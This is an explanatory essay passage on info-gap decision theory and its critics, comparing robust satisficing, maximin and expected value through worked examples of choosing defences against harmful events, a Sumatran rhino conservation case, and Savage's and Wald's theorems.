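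The theory also measures the potential for favourable surprises. This measure, called opportuneness, is the smallest horizon at which some value in the set would produce what the decision-maker considers a windfall. If the operator would consider a loss of 9 million a windfall, the targeted defence could achieve it with 11% fewer events than expected, but the generic defence would need 75% fewer. The targeted defence is more opportune because it needs the smaller reduction. Robustness and opportuneness can therefore favour different options, and Ben-Haim leaves decision-makers to choose between them according to their attitude to risk.

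### Captive breeding or a new reserve for the Sumatran rhino

Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, used the theory to re-examine a decision that had gone badly. By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhino survived only in a few small groups. In 1987 other researchers compared ways of saving it and found that captive breeding had the highest expected value. When conservationists tried it, the population did not grow, and capturing wild animals seriously harmed at least some of the groups.

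Regan and colleagues simplified the decision to three options and four possible causes of decline. They estimated the probability of each cause, and the chance that the population would last 30 years for each combination of option and cause. They chose these numbers subjectively, to illustrate the method.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Captive breeding | New reserve | Moving animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
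| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected chance of survival | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

Captive breeding has the highest expected chance of survival mainly because it would work so well against poaching. It would do almost nothing about the most likely cause, demographic accidents, which are chance runs of deaths or failed births that can wipe out a small population. With a new reserve, the chance of survival varies less from cause to cause and is at least 0.09 for all of them.

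The researchers let every number in the table be wrong by up to the same fraction *h*, while keeping the probabilities of the four causes adding up to 1. They required a minimum expected chance of survival. They report that a new reserve becomes better than captive breeding once *h* reaches about 0.15, and that captive breeding becomes the worst of the three options beyond about 0.4. They recommend captive breeding for a required chance of 0.12, though they warn that it can tolerate little error, and the reserve for a required chance of 0.07.

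The published table and formulas give a weaker result. In the worst case at horizon *h*, every chance of survival falls by the fraction *h*, and demographic accidents become more likely at the expense of the other causes. The expected chance of survival is then

(1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h) for captive breeding, and (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h) for a new reserve

These are equal when *h* is about 0.41, where the expected chance of survival is about 0.07. Captive breeding drops to last place only when *h* reaches about 0.71. The preference therefore reverses at errors of about 41% instead of 15%, and the two options are almost tied at a required chance of 0.07. A manager who required a chance much above 0.07 would still choose captive breeding.

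The failure of captive breeding in practice is also weak evidence for the method. Regan and colleagues list several possible explanations, including inaccurate estimates, bad luck and a cause of decline missing from the table. Varying the numbers in the table addresses only inaccurate estimates.

### When greater robustness means a better chance of success

Tolerating a larger error is of little use if errors of that size hardly ever happen. A decision-maker would like to know that the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) proves theorems about when this is true. A longer version, *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), gives the conditions and proofs in full. Ben-Haim calls the match between ranking options by robustness and ranking them by probability of success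 the proxy property, because robustness can then stand in for a probability that nobody can calculate.

Ranking choices by robustness can give a different order from ranking them by probability of success. Suppose one pump works at any flow between 50% and 150% of the estimate, and another works between 70% and 1,000%. The first has a robustness of 0.5 and the second 0.3, because the second fails if the flow is more than 30% below the estimate. But if the true flow is probably several times the estimate, the second pump is much more likely to work.

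In the simplest case that Ben-Haim covers, the proxy property holds under these conditions:

- The result depends on a single uncertain number, and the loss only ever rises, or only ever falls, as that number increases.
- Neither the sets U(h, û) nor the true probability distribution depends on which option the decision-maker chooses.
- Both options have a robustness above zero and below infinity, and the sets grow without sudden jumps.

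The operator who is uncertain only about the number of events meets these conditions. With a limit of 20, the targeted defence succeeds if there are at most 2.11 events, and the generic defence succeeds if there are at most 3. The generic defence would therefore succeed in every year that the targeted defence would, so it is at least as likely to meet the limit whatever the probabilities are. The operator doesn't need a good estimate either, because starting from û = 0.5 or û = 2 would change the robustness figures but leave the generic defence ahead.

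Ben-Haim uses the same theorem to explain how animals look for food. Suppose an animal gains energy at a known rate of 1 unit a day where it is, and could move to a site with an estimated but very uncertain rate of 1.1. Moving early gives the highest expected intake. But if the animal needs less than 1 unit to survive the night, staying longer at the familiar site is more robust and makes it more likely to survive, while if it needs more than 1 unit, it should move early. Ben-Haim suggests this could help explain why animals often don't seem to maximise their intake, though he describes the model as much simpler than real foraging.

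A choice that is more likely to keep the loss below a limit can still have a higher average loss. If harmful events do average one a year, the generic defence is at least as likely to keep the loss below 20 million, but it costs the operator 2 million a year more on average. Its average loss is lower only if events average more than 1.4 a year.

The most general theorem allows the choice of option to affect the uncertainty. The proxy property then holds if and only if the sets and the true distribution are "coherent". Testing for coherence means finding the largest value of *u* that each option can tolerate, and measuring how far that limit lies beyond the edge of the set. Coherence requires that *u* be more likely to stay within the limit for the option with the larger margin. (If the loss rises as *u* falls, the same test applies to the smallest value.) This condition nearly restates the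 conclusion, and someone who doesn't know the distribution can't check it directly.

Another theorem covers distributions that become identical after a suitable rescaling. For example, if the options change only the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, measuring errors from each option's average in units of its spread makes the distributions identical. The decision-maker needs to know how to rescale the distributions, but not their shape.

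Ben-Haim argues that competition can solve the problem of checking. Animals or firms whose picture of the uncertainty happens to be coherent survive more often, so good rules of thumb spread without anyone understanding why. This is plausible for foraging, which animals do every day, but it is much less reassuring for a rare disaster, because an operator may get no second attempt.

The conditions also restrict what the theorems can show about defences. A targeted defence usually handles one hazard well and others badly, so its merits depend on at least two uncertain numbers. Ben-Haim shows that an analyst can often combine several uncertainties into one, such as the total loss. But the distribution of that total usually depends on which defence the operator buys, in which case the simple theorem doesn't apply. Attackers may also adapt to a defence, for example by writing hidden instructions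 that a company's new filter misses. In the abstract of a talk, *Info-Gaps Methods for Decision Support*, Ben-Haim (2007) stated without these conditions that a robust-satisficing decision has a better probability of survival than one that optimises on the best model, but the theorems support that claim only where the conditions hold.

### Robust satisficing as a norm

In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) defend robust satisficing without relying on the theorems. They argue that it is often the right standard for a rational decision, not just a shortcut for people who lack the time or ability to find the best option.

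Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. The textbook method is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance, and pick the highest total. But the student has to guess how good each department is, what will matter to them in a few years, and how it will feel to study there. Some influences, such as whether a favourite professor will leave, are hard to predict. The student could put a probability on each guess, but Schwartz and colleagues think many of these probabilities would be made up. They recommend asking which college would still be satisfactory if the guesses were wrong.

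Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s, justified it by the limits of the human mind. In his view, an ideal reasoner would still look for the best option. Schwartz and colleagues argue instead that the information needed for a probability sometimes doesn't exist, so even an ideal reasoner has no expected value to maximise. They accept that satisficing is only a practical compromise when more research could supply the probabilities but isn't worth the effort, and that people will disagree about which situation they are in.

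Schwartz and colleagues argue that a student can compare the robustness of two colleges without estimating how likely faculty are to leave. If Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them and remain acceptable. They offer this example in reply to the objection that robustness relies on hidden probabilities, since tolerating a wider range of conditions matters only if those conditions might occur.

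The example is persuasive partly because nothing suggests that professors are more likely to leave one college than the other. If all three biologists at Brown were about to retire and the one at Swarthmore had just arrived, counting professors would be a poor guide. The obvious way to account for that difference is to judge how likely each departure is. *Tough enough?* (2022) examines a related challenge to robust satisficing in RDM, that the rule may seem plausible only because people implicitly think in probabilities.

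A critic could also try to fit robustness into ordinary decision theory by counting it as one more thing that people value. Schwartz and colleagues answer that confidence in a result is not part of the result, since an investor can deposit cash in a bank but not confidence. Any measure of risk added to the calculation would also rest on estimates that might be wrong, so someone could still ask how much error that measure would tolerate. This process has to stop somewhere, and they say it stops when people judge what they know and what they don't.

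They extend the argument to some cases where probabilities are available. Several good colleges may have nearly the same expected value, but only some would remain good after a setback. Robustness is then a reasonable way to choose between them. Someone who believes in maximising expected value could accept this much, because choosing the more robust college sacrifices almost no expected value.

The argument is more contentious where robustness requires giving up a lot, because it then depends on having a good reason for the requirement. Schwartz and colleagues describe an investor who wants $1 million at retirement and looks for the strategy that will provide it under the widest range of conditions. The investor's threshold is partly a matter of choice, whereas biology sets the threshold for an animal that will starve below a certain intake. For the investor, $990,000 would be nearly as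 good as $1 million and $100,000 would be far worse, but a rule based only on reaching $1 million treats both as failures.

Decision-makers can reduce this problem by checking more than one limit. Suppose the operator has a yearly budget of 12 million and would go bankrupt at a loss above 50 million. At the bankruptcy limit, the generic defence has a robustness of 9.5 and the targeted defence 4.4. At the budget limit, the targeted defence has a robustness of 0.22 and the generic defence has none. Info-gap theory shows what each choice would give up, but the operator still has to decide whether staying within budget matters more than avoiding bankruptcy.

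## The case against info-gap theory's measure of robustness

The operator compared defences by how far the number of harmful events could stray from the estimate before the yearly loss passed a limit. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, thinks this is a poor way to choose when the estimate is unreliable. At the end of 2006 he began a campaign against info-gap theory in Australia, where several research centres were promoting it. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, part of that campaign, he calls it a "voodoo decision theory" because its users put in a number they admit may be a wild guess and then treat the resulting ranking as reliable.

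In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) argues that the measure leaves out most of the conditions that might occur, that the recommended choice changes with the estimate, and that the theory renames an old rule. A reader can accept any one of these criticisms and reject the others.

### Nothing beyond the nearest failure counts

An analyst measures an option's robustness by widening the sets around the estimate until they include a value at which the option breaks the limit. How the option performs further out has no effect on the measure.

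Suppose the operator, who still expects one event a year and can accept a loss of 20 million, receives a third offer, option R. Under this contract the operator's own staff handle events at rates of up to 1.6 a year, and an outside team takes over at any higher rate. The staff cope well up to 1.5 events a year. Between 1.5 and 1.6 they are overstretched and the loss rises above 20 million, but at every other rate, however high, it stays below. (Option R is as invented as the other two.)

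| Option | Event rates at which the loss exceeds 20 million | Robustness from an estimate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | Above 2.11 | 1.11 |
| Generic defence | Above 3 | 2.0 |
| Option R | Between 1.5 and 1.6 | 0.5 |

Robust satisficing ranks option R last. Yet at five events a year, losses would be 46 million with the targeted defence and 28 million with the generic defence, while option R would still meet the limit. Option R fails only in a narrow band of rates, but its score would be the same if it failed at every rate above 1.5. Such narrow failures occur in engineering. For example, a turbine shaft may shake dangerously around one speed and run smoothly at higher ones.

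Sniedovich proves more generally that the best robustness score does not depend on how wide the full range of possibilities is, provided that the range extends a little past the first failure. The generic defence scores 2.0 whether the rate of events could reach 4 a year or 4,000. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, calls the part of the range that does not affect the result a "No Man's Land". In an earlier review, Sniedovich (2009) drew two options much like the generic defence and option R, and the one that broke the requirement over most of the range scored as more robust.

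Ben-Haim denies that the theory is local in this sense. In *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory* (2010), he points out that an analyst draws a family of sets around the estimate, and that the family usually expands without limit. This is true, but an option's score depends only on the sets throughout which it performs acceptably. Option R's good results above 1.6 don't raise its score, however far the sets expand.

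Ben-Haim (2012) gives a more persuasive reply in a later paper, *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*. He says that a small robustness justifies confidence only close to the estimate, while a large one justifies it over a wide range. A local measure can therefore still cover a wide range, as the generic defence's score of 2.0 does by covering every rate from zero to three times the estimate. Sniedovich describes the region covered in one of his examples as a minute part of the whole, but the whole in that example has no limits, so any finite region would be a minute part of it.

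Sniedovich also goes too far when he says that an option like R is plainly more robust. To say that it succeeds over "most" of the range, he needs a measure of how much of the range each failure takes up, and the width of an interval is no better a guide to its probability than the number of columns in a loss table. If the rate could never exceed 3.05, the generic defence would fail over a band only half as wide as option R's. Without some idea of which rates are likely, the operator can't tell which option is better.

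The example shows only that the option with the higher robustness score is not necessarily the safer one. The score measures how far the estimate can be off with the option still guaranteed to keep the loss acceptable. Option R, for instance, will keep the loss under 20 million if the true rate is within 50% of the estimate, and that statement is correct however bad the estimate is. But an option with a smaller guaranteed range may still keep the loss under 20 million at nearly every rate outside that range.

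The problem disappears when one option succeeds under every condition where the other succeeds, and under some where it fails. The generic defence has this advantage over the targeted one at a limit of 20 million. Sniedovich accepts that robustness near the estimate can reflect overall robustness in such cases, such as when a single uncertain number moves the result in only one direction, but he calls these cases extremely naive. They also don't need info-gap analysis, because the operator can compare 2.11 with 3 directly, without an estimate.

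### How the estimate can reverse the ranking

If an operator expects four events a year instead of one, the generic defence would lose 24 million at the expected rate. That exceeds the limit even if the estimate is right, so the defence's robustness is zero. Option R's nearest failure is at 1.6 events a year, which is 2.4 below the estimate, or 60% of it. Its robustness is therefore 0.6, and it moves from last place to first.

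| Estimated events per year | Targeted defence | Generic defence | Option R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The options are the same in every row of this table. The most robust option changes at an estimate of 2.3, midway between the failures at 1.6 and 3. An operator under deep uncertainty may have no good reason to start from an estimate of 2 instead of 2.6, yet the choice between the generic defence and option R depends on which they use.

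Sniedovich makes the same point with an investor who divides a sum between two assets and needs each unit of money to be worth at least 10 at the end. If the estimated values of the assets are û₁ and û₂, and the investor treats errors in both alike, the most robust share to put in the first asset is

(û₁ − 10) / (û₁ + û₂ − 20)

or the nearest possible share if the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1. With estimates of 16 and 14, the investor should put 60% in the first asset. With estimates of 20 and 20 the share is 50%, and the robustness nearly doubles, from 7.2 to 14.1. If the estimates always add up to 30, the share can be anything from nothing, for estimates of 10 and 20, to everything, for 20 and 10. Sniedovich asks why anyone should prefer the answer from one starting point to the answer from another when all of them are guesses.

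It can be reasonable for a recommendation to change with the estimate. Someone who has evidence that the first asset will be worth 20 and the second 10 has a good reason to buy the first, and almost any decision rule would favour it. The complaint has force only if the estimate carries very little information. Sniedovich accepts this and argues that the theory "cannot have it both ways": if the estimate is good enough to make the results reliable, the uncertainty was never severe, and if the uncertainty is severe, the results are unreliable.

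The dilemma leaves out a common situation, in which analysts have data and some understanding but can't responsibly say how large their errors might be. Ben-Haim's examples include conflicting climate models and the release of a new species into an ecosystem. In the second case, ecologists may have good field studies of the species from another continent. Those studies are better than a wild guess, even though nobody can put a limit on how differently it will behave in its new home.

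The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich (2011) quotes in another review, considers info-gap's reliance on one estimate both a virtue and a weakness. Analysts can work from their best scientific model without averaging several, but they then have to justify that model. Some answer that they are using the best estimate they have, which Sniedovich calls an excuse on his web page *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*. He is right that being the best available doesn't show that an estimate is close to the truth.

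How far an operator should trust the estimate therefore depends on the evidence behind it. An operator whose logs show about one event a year over the past decade has a reason to start from 1, but an operator who picked 1 because no event had yet been reported and zero seemed too optimistic should repeat the analysis from several starting points. If the ranking changes, as it does in the table, the choice depends on how likely rates between 1.5 and 1.6 are compared with rates above 3.

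### Info-gap robustness as a form of maximin

In his book on info-gap theory, Ben-Haim called it "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich replies that it is a special case of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had formulated by 1945. Sniedovich's proof treats info-gap analysis as a game against nature.

The operator chooses an option *a* and also a horizon *h*, which amounts to a bet that *a* will meet the limit throughout the set U(h, û). Nature then picks the value *u* in that set that is worst for the operator. The payoff is

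f(a, h, u) = h if L(a, u) ≤ Lc, and −∞ if L(a, u) > Lc

If any value in the set breaks the limit, nature picks it and the operator gets −∞. If no value does, the operator gets *h*. The most that the operator can secure with option *a* is therefore the largest horizon at which every value meets the limit, which is the robustness ĥ(a, Lc). Taking the best option as well gives

max over (a, h) of [min over u in U(h, û) of f(a, h, u)] = max over a of ĥ(a, Lc)

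The left side is a maximin problem and the right side is info-gap theory's decision rule. With option R and an estimate of 1, the operator can safely bet 0.5. If they bet 0.6, nature picks a rate of 1.55 and they lose everything. With the generic defence, they can safely bet 2.

Ben-Haim answers that the two rules sometimes lead to different choices and so can't be the same. To illustrate his argument with the operator's numbers, suppose the operator believes that the rate could reach 2 events a year but no more. The worst loss is then 19 million with the targeted defence and 16 million with the generic one, so the operator would choose the generic defence under maximin. But if the operator has to stay within a budget of 12 million, which neither defence can guarantee, they would choose the targeted defence under robust satisficing, because that defence is more robust at that limit.

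Both men are correct, because they are comparing different things. Ben-Haim's example applies maximin to losses over a fixed set of rates. Sniedovich's proof applies maximin to horizons, with a set that grows as the operator bets more. Ben-Haim concedes that anyone can describe a robust satisficer as a maximin decision-maker by attributing a suitable belief about the horizon to the satisficer, but he adds that real decision-makers can't adopt such a belief just because it would make the worst case acceptable.

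The proof weakens the claim that the theory is radically new, but it doesn't show that the theory gives bad advice. Maximin is so flexible that even maximising expected value can be written as a maximin rule, if each option's payoff is its expected value and there is only one possible state of the world. Sniedovich himself approves of maximin in other settings, and says that info-gap theory's fault is its reliance on a single estimate and the values near it.

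The proof still helps to explain option R's low score. An option's info-gap robustness depends only on the nearest failure, just as its maximin ranking depends only on the worst number in its row of the loss table. The proof is also useful in practice, as Ben-Haim acknowledges, because many of the computing methods that mathematicians have developed for maximin problems can also calculate info-gap robustness.

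Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, adds that the measure is equivalent to the radius of stability, which dates from about 1960 and is the size of the largest region around a chosen point within which a system stays stable. This comparison is a bigger problem for info-gap theory than the one with maximin, because the radius of stability was meant for small deviations from a value that people largely trust. An engineer who knows an aircraft's loaded weight to within a few per cent can use it to check that the autopilot will cope with the remaining error, and doesn't need to consider what would happen at ten times the weight. When the starting value is a guess, the engineer's reason for ignoring distant values no longer applies. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls it incautious to use this measure under severe uncertainty.

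Sniedovich prefers a worst-case analysis over the full range of possibilities, or over a good representation of it. Ben-Haim objects that a meaningful worst case may not exist. If analysts include everything that the laws of science permit, the result may be too conservative to be useful, and when they understand a process poorly, they can't identify the limits of what is possible.

The operator's choice between the generic and targeted defences supports him. The loss under each defence keeps rising with the number of events, so if that number has no upper limit, neither loss does, and maximin can't rank the defences. Capping the loss at everything the firm owns doesn't help, because the worst case is then bankruptcy under both. Info-gap theory does give an answer. But analysts can also get one by choosing a wide, finite range for the number of events and stating it openly, as they do in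 robust decision making. They then have to defend the range, just as an info-gap analyst has to defend the estimate.

### Hidden judgements about plausibility and distance

In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the theory. They criticised its dependence on the estimate and its local character, as well as the arbitrary way users describe errors and the ad hoc way they bring in plausibility.

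Info-gap theory does without probabilities, but a robustness of 2.0 does not help the operator until they decide whether a tripled rate of events is a realistic worry. If they conclude that such a large error is implausible and that the generic defence is therefore safe, they have judged how likely the error is. Sniedovich (2008) later added to his page, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, a passage in which Hayes and colleagues call such appeals to plausibility incompatible with the theory's core premise.

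Ben-Haim openly says that analysts must judge how much robustness is enough. Sniedovich thinks plausibility also enters earlier. In his *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap*, he argues that users could not justify concentrating on one estimate and its surroundings without assuming something about where the truth is likely to lie.

A user of the theory could reply that they assume only that small errors are more plausible than large ones. This assumption is often reasonable, and it is much weaker than a full set of probabilities. It gives the operator a reason to start at the estimate and work outwards, but it is too weak to justify the ranking. Suppose the rate has a 3% chance of being between 1.5 and 1.6, and a 10% chance of being between 3 and 8. Any particular rate near 1.5 is then much more likely than any particular rate above 3, as the assumption requires.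 But option R has a 97% chance of meeting the limit, while the generic defence has only a 90% chance.

Ben-Haim's simplest theorem linking robustness to the probability of success does not cover this example, because option R's loss rises and then falls as the number of events increases. Such exceptions may be the norm. Sniedovich quotes a 2009 doctoral thesis by Lior Davidovitch, written in Ben-Haim's department at the Technion, which concludes that strong theorems of this kind are likely to be very rare when the uncertainty has more than one dimension.

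Which option is more robust can also depend on how the analyst measures distance from the estimate. Suppose the operator estimates 2.25 events a year. The nearest rate at which option R fails is 0.65 below the estimate, and the nearest for the generic defence is 0.75 above it, so the generic defence is more robust. But the operator might instead measure errors as ratios, so that twice the estimate is as large an error as half of it. By that measure, option R tolerates an error of up to a factor of 1.41 and the generic defence up to a factor of 1.33, so option R is more robust. Both measures are natural, and the operator may have no evidence that favours either.

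When several quantities are uncertain, the analyst must also decide how an error in one compares with an error in another. Sniedovich's general formula for the investor includes weights for this purpose. With estimates of 16 and 14 and equal weights, the formula puts 60% of the money into the first asset. If the analyst allows the first asset's value to err by twice as much as the second's, that share falls to 27%. An investor with a long price history for one asset and a short one for the other could defend unequal weights, but would do so by arguing that large errors are more plausible for the asset with the short history. The choice of weights can therefore also depend on unstated judgements about likelihood.

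Hayes and colleagues found that ecologists applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain parameters. They typically ignored errors in the structure of the model and dependence between the parameters, which can be just as severe. The operator could make the same mistake by varying the number of events while holding the loss from each one fixed. An attacker who strikes more often may also have learned to do more damage each time. Hayes and colleagues ask users to explain why the theory should give useful answers in their particular case, rather than adopt it by default whenever uncertainty is severe.

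### Robustness as a test of one decision

Mark Burgman, an ecologist who worked on the Sumatran rhino study, defended a more limited use of the theory in 2008. He argued that people eventually have to commit to a decision, such as buying land for a reserve or building a fence instead of moving a population. However they made that decision, they then want to know how far conditions could depart from the model behind it before the result became unacceptable. This is a form of sensitivity testing, in which analysts change a calculation's inputs to see when the conclusion changes.

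Sniedovich answers that conservation scientists don't use the theory this way. He says he knows of no publication in the field that applies it only to test a decision already made, and he quotes several, including the rhino study, that recommend it for finding good decisions under severe uncertainty. This is a fair reply to Burgman as a description of the literature, but it doesn't show that the more limited use is bad. An operator who has already bought the generic defence benefits from knowing that it will break the limit if there are more than three events a year. They can watch the rate and arrange extra help if it passes 2.5.

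Sniedovich also objects when ecologists say, as they often do, that the theory shows how wrong they can be and still get an acceptable result. With option R and an estimate of 1, the operator could be wrong by a factor of ten and still meet the limit. The score of 0.5 instead measures how large an error can be if every smaller error must be harmless too. That is a sensible measure for a single defence, as long as people don't take it for a complete account of where the defence works.

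In 2014 Burgman and Helen Regan, who led the rhino study, argued in a letter to the journal *Ecological Applications* that info-gap theory fills a gap in ecologists' methods. Sniedovich replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) that the radius of stability and maximin had filled any such gap decades earlier. Those methods did come first, but an old method may still be useful to ecologists who had not been using it. The two sides have argued mostly from theorems and constructed examples. Comparing real decisions made with and without the method would be better evidence of whether it improves them.

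### Hazards far from the estimate

People buy a generic defence largely for protection under conditions that they don't expect. A high info-gap score is weak evidence of such protection. If an unlisted hazard raised the rate to five events a year, both the generic and the targeted defence would break the limit, and nothing in the two scores would tell the operator that one loss would be 28 million and the other 46 million. (Sniedovich has a further objection to applying the theory to hazards that are missing from the model altogether, since no value of *u* represents them.)

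A low score is no better as evidence against a generic defence. Suppose the company with an AI agent in its accounts system restricts the agent to working on a copy, and staff must approve its changes. Staff check carefully up to 50 changes a day but start to skim above that, and software stops the agent at 60. The restriction then fails only on days with between 50 and 60 changes. If the company expects 40 a day, the restriction's robustness is 0.25, because it starts to fail 25% above that estimate. A filter that works well up to 80 changes a day and always fails above that would score 1.0, although a fault that made the agent propose thousands of changes would defeat the filter but not the restriction.

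The analysis is more useful to this company for improving the restriction than for comparing it with the filter. It locates the nearest failure, at 50 changes a day, which the company can remove by having the software stop the agent at 50 instead of 60. The restriction then holds however many changes the agent attempts. The operator could repair option R in the same way, by calling in the outside team at 1.5 events a year.

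Not every weakness is so easy to remove. When one defence fails close to the estimate and the other fails far from it, listing the conditions under which each fails is more informative than giving a pair of scores. The operator would see that option R fails between 1.5 and 1.6 events a year and that the generic defence fails above 3. They would still have to judge which failure is more likely and which would cost more, and info-gap theory provides no way to make that judgement.

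## The case for expected value: put a probability on the unlisted hazard

An operator who uses info-gap theory to compare defences still has to judge which failures are more likely. Defenders of expected value think the operator should make those judgements openly and from the start. They would assign a probability to every state of the world, including the state in which an unlisted hazard strikes, and choose the option with the best average result.

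### Doing one's best with poor probabilities

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle how likely each outcome is. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad quote his advice to keep to expected value theory anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values".

Someone who follows this advice plans for more than the most likely outcome. Broome (2013) gives the example of a fire extinguisher in *A Small Chance of Disaster*. A house will probably never catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one may outweigh the price of the extinguisher. He thinks climate scientists have concentrated too much on likely outcomes. In more than half of the estimates he discusses, doubling the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere has over a 5% chance of eventually warming it by more than 6.7°C.

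An analyst who uses expected value has to ask both how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is, so an unlikely disaster doesn't automatically decide the choice, whereas maximin ignores likelihood. Broome points out that the climate change we should expect will kill tens of millions of people, and that a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing billions also amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths.

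Broome averages how good or bad the outcomes are, not how much money they involve. His *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, written for a British government review in 2006, traces this idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost more than 50 million has reason to treat a loss of 100 million as far more than twice as bad as a loss of 50 million.

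The formal defence of this approach starts from axioms about preferences. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and decision in climate change economics*, describe the most important result, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered preferences between "acts", each of which has an outcome in every state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying a useless umbrella if it doesn't. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is roughly that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

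Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his axioms chooses as if they had a probability for each state and maximised expected utility, where utility is a number representing how much they value an outcome. The probabilities come from the person's preferences, so the proof doesn't require data on past frequencies. Broome also stresses that the axioms apply even where there are no objective probabilities. On this view, an operator with no data on unlisted hazards is in the same position as one with poor data on hazard A, and each should estimate the probability as best they can.

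### How likely the unlisted hazard must be

The operator's loss table has entries for an unlisted hazard but no probability for it. Suppose the operator can estimate the rest from experience. If no unlisted hazard strikes, there is a 0.90 chance of no failure, a 0.08 chance of hazard A and a 0.02 chance of hazard B. The expected loss from the targeted defence, in millions, is then

0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 80 = 2.9

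The same calculation gives 6.14 for the mixed defence and 8.6 for the generic one. Now let *p* be the chance that an unlisted hazard strikes. The other states share the remaining 1 − p, so the expected losses are

- targeted: 2.9(1 − p) + 100p = 2.9 + 97.1p
- mixed: 6.14(1 − p) + 65p = 6.14 + 58.86p
- generic: 8.6(1 − p) + 45p = 8.6 + 36.4p

The targeted and mixed defences have equal expected losses when 3.24 = 38.24*p*, which makes *p* about 8.5%. The mixed and generic defences are equal when 2.46 = 22.46*p*, which makes *p* about 11%. The operator should therefore buy the targeted defence if *p* is below 8.5%, the mixed defence if it is between 8.5% and 11%, and the generic defence if it is above 11%.

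| Chance of an unlisted hazard | Targeted defence | Mixed defence | Generic defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 7.8 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| 40% | 41.7 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

The operator only has to judge which side of a threshold *p* is on, as with the simpler break-even figure of one in twelve, so managers who put *p* at 15% and 40% should both vote for the generic defence. Mistakes near the thresholds also cost little. When *p* is 10%, the best and worst of the three defences differ by only about 0.6 million, so an operator who can't tell whether *p* is 9% or 12% can guess without losing much.

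Mistakes far from the thresholds are more expensive. At 40%, the targeted defence loses 18.5 million more than the generic one on average, whereas at 1% the generic defence loses only 5.1 million more than the targeted one.

An operator who is unsure about *p* can also average their guesses, because each expected loss rises linearly with *p*. Suppose they think *p* is probably 2%, but allow a one-in-five chance that it is as high as 50%. The average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, just enough to favour the generic defence, even though 2% is far below the threshold. Weitzman (2012) argues similarly about climate change in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*. If people are unsure how quickly the probability of harm declines as the harm gets worse, then the worse the harm they are considering, the more weight they should give to the pessimistic possibilities. Doubt about a probability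 can therefore be a reason for precaution within expected utility theory.

The thresholds depend on the other numbers. If the chance of hazard A were 20% instead of 8%, and the chance of no failure fell to match, the thresholds would rise from 8.5% and 11% to about 11% and 15%, because the targeted defence would be needed more often. The thresholds are more sensitive to the losses in the last column. If the generic defence allowed a loss of 55 million from an unlisted hazard instead of 45 million, *p* would have to be nearly 20% before the generic defence was better than the mixed one. At 70 million, the generic defence would never be the best choice. An operator who is confident about *p* but has only guessed at the losses therefore learns little from the calculation.

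The operator can also adjust the losses to reflect a requirement such as avoiding bankruptcy. Suppose the firm would go bankrupt at any loss above 50 million, and its owners consider bankruptcy as bad as an ordinary loss of 200 million. Replacing every entry above 50 with 200 makes the generic defence the best choice once *p* passes about 2%, and the mixed defence is never best. This answers the complaint that expected value ignores ruin, but the owners have to judge how much worse bankruptcy is than an ordinary loss. A robust satisficer can avoid that judgement by treating the requirement as a strict limit.

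### What the complete class theorems prove

Defenders of expected value also argue that people who use other rules don't really avoid using probabilities. Their argument relies on Abraham Wald's complete class theorems from the 1940s, which concern dominated options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

The simplest version assumes finitely many states and options. It also assumes that the decision-maker can choose between options by lottery and is willing to judge a lottery in each state by its average loss. Under these conditions, an option is undominated if and only if it has the lowest expected loss for some set of state probabilities that are all above zero.

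An example shows why the test includes lotteries. Suppose the mixed defence were worse than it is, with losses of 5, 20, 65 and 80 in the four states. Neither the targeted nor the generic defence would have lower losses in every state, but an operator who tossed a fair coin to choose between them would have average losses of 3.5, 17.5, 60 and 72.5, which are lower in all four. So whatever the probabilities of the states, at least one of those two defences would have a lower expected loss than this version of the mixed defence, which could therefore never be the best choice. The actual mixed defence passes the test, since it is the best choice when *p* is 10%.

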